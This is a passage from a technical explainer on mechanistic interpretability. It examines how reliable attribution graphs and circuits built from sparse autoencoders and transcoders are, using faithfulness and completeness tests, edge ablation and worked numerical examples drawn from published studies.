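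Gradients also saved no time in Li's comparison. For 48 interventions at one position, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while exact recomputation took 2.9. The standard graph took 10.2, so the extra selection step added almost no time. Recomputation was still faster on the A100 at 768 interventions, but on an Apple M4 processor the margin graph matched it by 192. These timings cover a single block of a small model, which is quick to rerun, and measuring effects at the output would require running every later layer too. But there is little reason to estimate an ablation's effect on the next layer's features instead of recomputing it.

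### The same model with a different SAE

The active features also depend on the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed and matched the features of one with those of the other. Only 42 per cent of features had a close match in SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, and only 30 per cent did in a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs shared fewer features than ReLU SAEs. Two researchers could therefore explain the same forward pass with graphs that have mostly different nodes.

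The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and identified the features that almost never reappeared. Removing many of these had little effect on the model's next-word predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features harmed them much more. The unstable features also spanned similar regions of activation space in each SAE. This suggests that the SAEs often divided the same region in different ways. If so, reproducing a feature from one SAE would require combining several features from another.

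Li did this for whole graphs, writing the direction of each feature in one SAE as a weighted sum of up to 32 feature directions from the other. Edges can be translated with the same weights because they are linear in those directions. Suppose the direction of a feature in the first SAE is 0.7 times that of feature A plus 0.7 times that of feature B, both from the second. If A and B each have an edge of weight 2 to some later feature, the translated edge has weight 0.7 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.8.

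Li scored each translation by the share of the original graph's squared edge weights that it reproduced. For the whole graph, including inactive features, one-to-one pairing scored 0.22 and weighted sums scored 0.57. For the edges between features active in the first SAE, weighted sums scored 0.85 when they could include any feature in the second SAE, but only 0.47 when limited to its active features. In the example, if B falls below the cutoff, half the translated edge disappears and the edge's weight drops to 1.4.

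Most of the loss came from features that had narrowly missed the cutoff. Restoring the 10 per cent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, compared with 11 per cent for a random selection of the same size. Changing only the order of the training data, with the same initial weights, still produced a drop of 0.34. Graphs usually show only active features, so the lower score of 0.47 is the better guide to how much you could learn from one researcher's graph about another's.

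Seed dependence also appears in ReLU SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* ablated features in ReLU SAEs on image models and, separately, each feature's match from another seed. A pair passed if the two effects on the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the original feature's effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width, and none did when the matches were shuffled. Features with similar directions can have different effects because they can be active on different parts of an image. Comparing what the two features add to the activation wrongly predicted whether they would pass for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs, against 3.4 per cent when comparing their directions. A researcher with SAEs from two seeds could use the first comparison to check whether a feature in a graph has a counterpart with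 a similar effect.

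## Testing the selected features by ablating the rest

Even if some of a graph's edges are wrong, its features may still be the ones that produce the prediction. Researchers usually test this by measuring circuit faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains after ablating all the other nodes. The test doesn't use the edge scores, so errors in those scores can't affect it, and a good result doesn't show whether the edges are correct.

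### Scoring a circuit and its complement

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average output measure over a set of prompts. m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit takes its mean value, and m(∅) is the average when every node does. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.4 and the circuit 3.1, the faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.75. Subtracting m(∅) excludes the part of the score that the mean values alone produce, for example by preserving information that all the prompts share.

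The score can be higher than 1 if a circuit leaves out features that work against the correct answer. For example, m(C) might rise to 4.9, which gives 1.25. Omissions can also cancel, so a circuit that lacks one feature worth +1 and another worth −1 still scores 1. Averaging over prompts hides errors in the same way. If m(∅) is 0 and the model scores 4 on each of two prompts, a circuit that scores 7 on one and 1 on the other has a faithfulness of 1, although it explains neither forward pass well.

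To test completeness, researchers ablate the circuit itself and apply the same formula to everything else:

(m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal value is now 0. If ablating the circuit in the example leaves m at 0.76, the complement scores 0.36 / 3.6 = 0.1. A high score means the rest of the model can produce the behaviour by itself, as B could in the earlier example where either A or B was enough.

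A low complement score doesn't show that the circuit contains everything important. Suppose A activates B, B activates C, and only C affects the output. Ablating B removes the behaviour, so a circuit containing only B gets the ideal complement score of 0. But its faithfulness is also 0, because B has no effect once C is fixed at its mean. A circuit therefore needs to do well on both tests. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but one that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

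### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues ran both tests on four kinds of sentence, from simple ones ("The parents") to ones where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb ("The athlete that the managers like"). They varied the node threshold to get circuits of different sizes and scored each circuit on prompts they had not used to find it. For comparison, they used the same method to build circuits from neurons.

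Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In the complement test, ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every SAE error left in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to specific words and the test prompts contained different words. That is a sensible way to test whether a circuit generalizes, but it means the count of under 100 nodes describes only the later part of the forward pass. The embeddings and the first two of the model's six layers run normally, so the test doesn't check whether the graph has the right nodes there, including the embedding features that help detect whether the subject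 is plural.

The count also treats each SAE error as one node, although an error has 512 coordinates. Twenty error nodes would contain 10,240 numbers. The neuron circuits have no error nodes, so comparing 100 nodes with 1,500 neurons exaggerates the advantage of features. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot results without the errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors did relatively little damage, but removing the residual-stream errors limited how faithful any circuit could be. Much of the headline result therefore depends on the residual-stream errors, which no one can label.

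Error nodes can even make a worse SAE look better. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research sprint, notes that a poor SAE leaves more of the activation in its error, so a circuit needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness. In the extreme case, an SAE with no active features would leave everything that varies between prompts in the error, and a circuit made only of error nodes would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

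The 86-node diagram that Marks and colleagues drew also has a faithfulness of only 0.21, far below the headline result. It shows two ways the model makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. In one, features detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the clause boundary help move information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account is plausible, but nearly four-fifths of the behaviour requires nodes outside the diagram. The headline result covers four kinds of sentence, so the gap may be partly because this kind needs more nodes than the others.

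Marks and colleagues also tested selected features by editing a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those 55. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. This is good evidence that the features affect the classifier in the way their labels suggest. But they chose which features to ablate by looking at the texts that activate them and the words they promote, so the result did not depend on the edges in the graph.

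### Why wrong arrows can pass

The faithfulness test also doesn't evaluate the edges. It fixes the nodes outside the circuit at their means and lets those inside interact through the model's own weights, whether or not the researcher drew an edge between them. Raising the edge threshold until no edges remain would therefore leave the faithfulness of the 86-node circuit at 0.21.

A small example shows how badly wrong the arrows can be. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 when ablated, and the model computes

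C = 2A

D = 2B

m = C + D

The full model gives m = 4. Suppose a graph contains all four nodes but crosses the first two arrows, so that A points to D and B points to C. Keeping the four nodes and ablating everything else still gives m = 4, so the graph scores 1 even though two of its four arrows show influences that don't exist and it omits two real ones.

### Ablating edges instead of nodes

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov use a stricter test that ablates every edge outside the circuit. The nodes in their graphs are attention heads and MLPs, and each node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. For each node v, they replace this input with

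Σ [i × z + (1 − i) × z′]

The sum runs over the edges into v. For an edge from a node u, z is u's output in the current run and z′ is its output on a corrupted prompt. The switch i is 1 if the circuit contains the edge and 0 if it doesn't. A node can therefore send its current value along one edge and its corrupted value along another.

This test detects the crossed arrows. The graph lacks the edges from A to C and from B to D, so C receives A's corrupted value of 0, and D receives B's corrupted value. C and D become 0, m falls from 4 to 0, and the graph's faithfulness falls from 1 to 0.

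Hanna and colleagues used the test to compare ways of scoring the 32,491 edges of GPT-2-small. They tested edge attribution patching, the gradient method that Syed and colleagues had applied to such edges, and their own variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG averages the gradient at five points between the corrupted and clean input embeddings. The same five passes score every edge, whereas Marks and colleagues need separate passes for successive stages of the model. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the exact effect of patching each edge. They hoped to recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its edges.

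EAP-IG matched or beat the ordinary gradient on all six tasks. It improved faithfulness by about 0.1 for small circuits on the task of choosing a year later than a given one, and by at least 0.2 on the task of naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, the ordinary gradient's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. It had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and many of the attention heads it selected had no inputs. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimates effects at this MLP, among other places. Underestimating a single important edge can make a circuit unfaithful even if most of the other scores are good.

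On the sentences about John and Mary, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching soon exceeded 0.8.

EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful even though its scores weren't more accurate overall. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, always higher than the ordinary gradient's. But its total estimation error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges matched the exact ranking less closely than the gradient's did. Its advantage was mainly among the top 50 or so edges. A faithful circuit is therefore evidence that the method found the most important edges, but not that each edge's score is accurate.

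Exact scores don't guarantee a faithful circuit either. On a task where the model has to complete "diamonds, and other" with a word such as "gems", one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, but neither set of exact scores did. Patching measures each edge with the rest of the model intact, while the circuit test removes thousands of edges together. Hanna and colleagues also suspect the successful circuit may have left out attention heads that work against the correct answer.

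Running this test on a graph of SAE features would take more work. Attention, the MLP and the SAE's selection rule can all come between a feature and earlier features, so its coefficient is not a simple sum of their contributions. A researcher would have to go through the graph in layer order and recompute each later node from its own mixture of kept and ablated inputs. An 86-node graph would need at most 86 partial runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model.

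### Random and rewired graphs

A high score on the edge test needs a comparison, since an arbitrary graph with the same nodes might score nearly as well. One way to get a comparison is to shuffle which nodes the edges connect, keeping the number of edges into and out of each node and allowing only connections that are possible in the model. Doing this 100 times, and each time ablating the edges missing from the shuffled graph, gives a range of scores to compare with the original graph's score.

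If the original graph scores 0.75 and the rewired ones score between 0.6 and 0.8, the choice of nodes explains the result. If the rewired ones score about 0.1, the edges contain real information. This comparison doesn't work with node ablation, because all 101 graphs would get the same score.

Comparing a graph with a known circuit is a weaker check than ablation, because a graph can share most of the circuit's nodes and still be unfaithful if it lacks a few essential ones. Hanna and colleagues tested each task's circuit on other tasks and found that moderate overlap between two circuits did little to predict how faithful one would be on the other's task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for completing "diamonds, and other" had a node overlap of 0.58. The "diamonds" circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the "diamonds"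 task.

### Sensitivity to the ablation

All these scores also depend on the value that replaces an ablated node. Suppose ablated nodes are set to zero instead of their means, and the circuit in the opening example then scores 1.3 and the fully ablated model scores −0.5. Faithfulness falls from 0.75 to 1.8 / 4.5 = 0.4. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 paper by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, as showing that the standard measures can be fragile.

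Li and Subramani checked this for their own results, in which they ablated circuits and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. They took four of their six tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), whose prompts come with matched corrupted versions. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 for those found with EAP-IG and 0.80 for those found with relevance patching.

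Their overall conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, but some individual figures changed. They define a circuit's necessity as how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated than when a random set of nodes of the same size and type is ablated, divided by the model's normal accuracy. For the neuron circuits that relevance patching found in one version of Llama-3.2-3B, necessity fell from 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.36 with mean ablation. The choice of replacement value could matter more in a faithfulness test, which ablates nearly everything outside the circuit, than in these tests, which ablate only the circuit.

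### Do circuits stay the same across prompts?

A circuit that passes on average may not describe what happens on a given prompt. Li and Subramani tested this by taking 1,000 prompts per task and finding a separate circuit for each prompt, using the top 10 per cent of nodes. The task circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit.

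They also measured specificity by ablating each task's circuit and testing the model on all six tasks, which include addition, the sentences about John and Mary, and science questions. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses from ablating each of the other tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means a task's own circuit matters no more to it than the other tasks' circuits do on average.

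Across five models, EAP-IG circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks had a median reuse of 88.6 per cent but an average specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points. They were consistent mainly because they contained the same components for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent, with an average gap of 29.4 points and a median reuse of 3.9 per cent.

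SAE features might combine the strengths of both. Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma-2-2B, using a JumpReLU SAE on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. This table gives the gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy on each task.

| Nodes | Reuse across prompts | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
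| MLP neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features were much like neurons. Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where feature reuse was 41 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for neurons. Feature reuse was only 2 to 5 per cent for logical expressions and the science questions. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar reuse on the three tasks that Li and Subramani retested.

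The feature circuits were also about as necessary as the neuron circuits and about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. That supports Marks and colleagues' finding that a behaviour depends on fewer features than neurons, although the selection rule explains much of the difference in size. Li and Subramani selected 10 per cent of only the features whose values differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, but 10 per cent of all neurons. They cite a 2026 finding by Arora and colleagues that neuron circuits are just as sparse as feature circuits.

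On the sentences about John and Mary, ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating the top features for each individual prompt cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between prompts. A graph averaged over these prompts would therefore show the template and leave out the features that determine the answer.

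Li and Subramani held each SAE error at its clean value during these ablations. The errors contained as much as 53 per cent of the variance at one layer and could still carry some information about the answer, so the ablations may understate how much the model depends on the features. They also defined a circuit by its nodes alone. If the nodes change from prompt to prompt, the edges between them must change too, but even finding the same nodes for every prompt wouldn't show that the edges were correct.

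In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make circuits less dependent on wording. They take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on each paraphrase and average the results for each example. They then extract the main directions that the averaged gradients share, separately for each layer's attention and MLP. A component ranks highly if its weights contribute strongly to these directions and the gradients in its part of the layer are consistent across examples.

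The method doesn't need corrupted prompts to find a circuit. On six tasks in GPT-2-small, Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads in order of rank and measured how quickly the output changed. Their ranking did about as well as EAP-IG's or better, and on four tasks it was ahead within the first ten heads. On the sentences about John and Mary, each method's top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit previously found by hand.

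The patching results are hard to interpret exactly because the paper describes the patching in one place as inserting clean values into a corrupted run and in another as the reverse, and the two directions can identify different components. The scores also measure how well a ranking finds important heads, not whether two sets of paraphrases would give the same ranking. Because the method ranks heads and MLP matrices, its success doesn't show that graphs of SAE features would become more stable.

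### Feature circuits in a larger model

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The Gemma 9B study extends feature circuits to a larger model by using only four SAEs, placed roughly ten layers apart on the residual stream. Its circuits have no error nodes. The study trains a mask to keep or remove features so that the remaining ones reproduce the full model's logit difference, instead of scoring each feature separately. Because training evaluates the features together, it can account for features that substitute for each other or work only in combination.

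For a given number of features, this mask gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients on all four tasks in the study: agreement across a relative clause, the John and Mary task, and two tasks about predicting the output of Python code. One circuit reached a faithfulness of 95 per cent with fewer than 20 features. For predicting what happens when a program looks up a name in a dictionary, integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance. These results show that a small set of labelled features can sometimes be enough without including the SAE errors.

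A mask trained to reproduce the output might pick features that the full model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the study ablated five random 14-feature subsets of a 55-feature agreement circuit, both in the full model and in the circuit alone. The logit differences were similar in many cases, and ablating all 55 features reduced the full model to chance. On the complement test, the mask and integrated gradients both came close to the ideal score of 0, and integrated gradients was sometimes slightly closer. The mask's clear advantage was therefore in faithfulness, which it was trained to improve.

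The dictionary circuit relies on features that respond to repeated words, apparently to decide whether the requested name is in the dictionary. These features respond to any repetition, which led to the prediction that the model would fail when the name appears as a value instead of a key. When asked to look up "Ethan" in a dictionary that maps ages to names, the model gave a 66 per cent probability to a token that begins a number and only 8 per cent to the error message that Python would produce. This fits the explanation, but reversing the dictionary also changed the format of the prompt. Looking up a name that appears nowhere in the reversed dictionary would show whether the repetition caused the mistake.

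The study achieves this without drawing any edges. About ten layers of the model run intact between one SAE and the next, and the circuit shows which features must be present at each SAE but not how or when the model computes them. In the John and Mary task, a name has to pass through every SAE to reach the output, so the circuit needs features for that name at all four, even where the layers between them only carry it forward.

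## Graphs built from transcoders, where edges are exactly linear

An edge between SAE features in different layers usually runs through at least one MLP, whose nonlinearity is one of the main reasons gradients misestimate effects. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a weighted sum of learned directions. Each transcoder feature carries out part of the MLP's computation, rather than describing the result of a computation as an SAE feature does.

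In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge, Zhu and colleagues trained transcoders for the MLPs of GPT-2-small and SAEs for its embeddings and attention outputs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda also traced circuits through transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues later used essentially the same procedure to build their graphs.

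A transcoder still contains a ReLU or something like it, so the gain may not be obvious. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on neurons, each of which mixes signals from many features, so the effect of one feature depends on all the others. In a transcoder, the ReLU acts on the features themselves, and it passes a feature's input on unchanged for as long as the feature is active. Leaving layer normalization aside, an earlier feature with coefficient f and direction v therefore contributes

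f × (w · v)

to a later feature with detecting weights w. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and w is (1, 0.5), then w · v is 1, so the earlier feature contributes 2 when its coefficient is 2 and 3 when its coefficient is 3. The factor w · v comes from the trained weights alone and is the same for every prompt. An edge that passes through attention also depends on the prompt's attention weights, but it is linear once those are fixed.

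Because the contributions add up, each can be written as a share of the later feature's activation. Ge and colleagues did this for a feature that is active inside square brackets, using strings such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for opening brackets contributed 104.1 per cent of the activation at the "1"s, 102.6 per cent at the "2" and 314.2 per cent at the "3". A share above 100 per cent means that other features subtract from the activation. Most of the subtraction came from a feature for closing brackets, and the "3" is the only one of these tokens after a closing bracket.

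### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output direction for each MLP from that layer onwards. The predicted output of an MLP is the sum of the contributions from all features at its layer and earlier layers. Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty for having many active features.

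They trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph because each feature can write to several layers. In many models, a concept has to be amplified layer after layer. Per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of near-identical features, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may leave out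 steps that the original model takes.

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Still, a replacement that often makes a different prediction can't explain the original's prediction.

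For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position as a constant, and they fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values from the original run. As with the SAE error, every activation and logit then matches the original exactly, however poor the transcoder is. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

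### The edge formula

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the output logits. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

edge(s → t) = a × Σ w · (J v)

where a is the coefficient of s and w is the vector of t's detecting weights. The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. For each of them, v is the vector that s writes there, and J is the fixed matrix that carries this vector to t along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads.

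For example, suppose s has coefficient 2 and writes to two layers before t. If w · (J v) is 0.5 for one layer and 0.25 for the other, the edge is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The other edges into t might be −0.4 from a second feature, 0.3 from a token embedding and 0.6 from an error. The four edges add up to 2.0, exactly the input to t.

These edges still come from gradients. One backward pass from t, with the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalization divisors held constant, gives all the edges into t. The slope is no longer an approximation, because the function is linear when those quantities are fixed.

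The edges are exact for t's input but not always for its coefficient. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, so suppose t is active only when its input exceeds 1. Removing the second feature raises the input to 2.4, and the coefficient rises by 0.4, as the edge predicts. Removing s lowers the input to 0.5, below the threshold, so the coefficient falls from 2 to 0 instead of by the predicted 1.5. For the same reason, effects along a path of several edges need not be linear, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

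### Pruning and the two scores

To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along all possible paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80 per cent of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

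Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and embeddings rather than from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the token embeddings. Suppose that, after scaling, the output receives 0.75 of its input from feature A and 0.25 from an error, while A receives 0.4 from the embeddings and 0.6 from another error. The replacement score is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

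The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the non-error share of each node's input, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output itself has weight 1 and a share of 0.75, while A has weight 0.75 and a share of 0.4, so the score is

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.4) / 1.75 = 0.6

The graph gets credit for identifying A as the main input to the output, even though it mostly fails to explain A.

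On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", per-layer transcoders scored nearly as high as the cross-layer transcoder for completeness (0.78 against 0.80) but much lower for replacement (0.37 against 0.61). The per-layer transcoders' longer paths help explain the replacement gap. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64 per cent of the influence remains after two steps and 41 per cent after four.

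Pruned nodes count as errors, so the completeness score also measures what pruning loses. For one acronym prompt, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing graphs from them. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, in line with earlier implementations. The Llama transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and took 17 hours to train on eight H100 graphics processors, so such graphs no longer require an industrial laboratory. Its explained variance was only about 0.7 to 0.8, which suggests a larger reconstruction error than in Anthropic's 18-layer model. It still scored higher than that model, which is a reason not to compare scores across models and prompt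 sets.

A low score is a useful warning. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

A high score is harder to interpret, partly because the scores ignore signs. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from two other features and +1 from an error, for a total of 2. The error accounts for 1/20 of the input by absolute value, so the feature's inputs appear to be 95 per cent explained. But removing the error would halve the total, from 2 to 1.

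The larger problem is that both scores are calculated from the replacement model's own edges. If a transcoder reproduced every MLP output perfectly, both scores would be 1. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the MLP's, one that gives wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

Ge and colleagues evaluate circuits with a similar calculation. In a linear graph, the value of the output node equals the sum of the contributions from all the nodes with no inputs. After pruning, this sum gives the part of the output that the circuit accounts for, without any ablation. They consider this an advantage because backup components cannot compensate. But like the two scores, the calculation does not show how the original model would respond to a change.

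### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", but it doesn't show that an attention head attends to a token that came after an earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts.

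These graphs can leave out much of the computation, as in the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)" in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. The graph does not connect them to the choice because their influence runs through the attention pattern.

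Ge and colleagues had already shown how to trace attention back to features. The attention score between two positions comes from multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and both are sums over features. The score is therefore a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position:

score = Σ fₚ × gₑ × Mₚₑ

Here fₚ and gₑ are the coefficients of the two features, and Mₚₑ is a constant that depends on the attention head and the features' directions. They used this on a text that contains "WebM", where GPT-2-small later has to predict "M" after a second "Web". The pairs that contributed most to the relevant head's score combined a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier "M". The "Aunt Sally" graph lacks this kind of explanation.

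The method is exact for attention scores but not for attention weights, because a softmax converts the scores into weights. If a head's attention is already saturated, a feature pair can add a lot to the score and barely change the weight. The number of pairs is also a problem. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that the important behaviour is often spread over several heads.

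A later project by Kamath and colleagues (2025), cited in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), adds SAEs on attention or the residual stream to capture features relevant to attention. Draye and colleagues still freeze the attention weights in their 2026 library and list attention attribution as future work.

### Why the test needs the original model

Testing a graph inside the replacement model can't reveal whether the replacement is wrong. Suppose an MLP computes

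y = 3 × min(1, u)

and u is 2 on the prompt, so y is 3. The transcoder has learned y ≈ 1.4u, which gives 2.8 and leaves an error of 0.2. The local replacement model adds this error back as a constant:

y = 1.4u + 0.2

It also gives 3 at u = 2, and its graph has an edge of 2.8 from u to y. Halving u should therefore lower y by 1.4.

| Model | y when u = 2 | y when u = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
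| Local replacement model | 3 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Original model | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Running the experiment in the replacement model must confirm the prediction exactly, because the edge describes that model's arithmetic. We can see that the edge is wrong only by running the experiment in the original model. At u = 1 the transcoder's real error is 1.6, but the replacement model keeps it at 0.2.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) makes the same argument for image models. Ablations in the replacement model agree with the graph by definition, so the paper ablates features in the original model instead.

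### Perturbing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and, starting from the MLP outputs of an ordinary run, calculate what each output in that range would be if the feature's contribution to it changed. They then hold the outputs at those values and let MLPs after that range respond normally. They keep the attention weights unchanged, so the test doesn't cover influence through attention patterns either.

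Fixing the MLP outputs prevents double counting. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the layer 3 MLP produces that contribution only because it reads the output of layer 2. If the outputs are not fixed, subtracting 1 at layer 2 also removes the contribution at layer 3, so subtracting 1 at layer 3 would remove it twice.

If the range ends early, the feature's later contributions remain in place, but if it ends late, the fixed outputs overwrite the responses the researcher wants to measure.

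A direct edge is almost certain to pass this test because, with attention frozen and the intervening MLPs held fixed, the change that reaches the target is nearly the same linear sum that defines the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is what happens further downstream. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but whether C also weakens depends on the original model's MLPs.

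Their case studies usually supported the graphs. One traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, with separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the final-digit path and left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. These results therefore support the separation of the two paths better than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

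These experiments tested the direction of an effect more than its size. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several related features together and used the range of layers that had the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed meaningfully. In an acronym example, reversing a single feature that promotes the letter A had a minor effect on the answer, and they had to multiply its value by −5 to see a clear effect.

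They also ran broader tests on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph. A feature's total influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the size of the feature's activation did. Following paths through the graph therefore adds information that a list of active features lacks.

Across pairs of features, the graph's influence of one feature on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the second after ablating the first. This is good evidence that the graphs can separate strong influences from weak ones in the original model. It is weaker evidence that the edges are accurate, because a rank correlation ignores the sizes of the effects. The comparison also used absolute values, so an edge with the wrong sign would not count against the graph. Finally, the patching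 covered only the feature's own layer and the next two, so for nearby targets it mostly measured direct effects, which are almost certain to match the graph.

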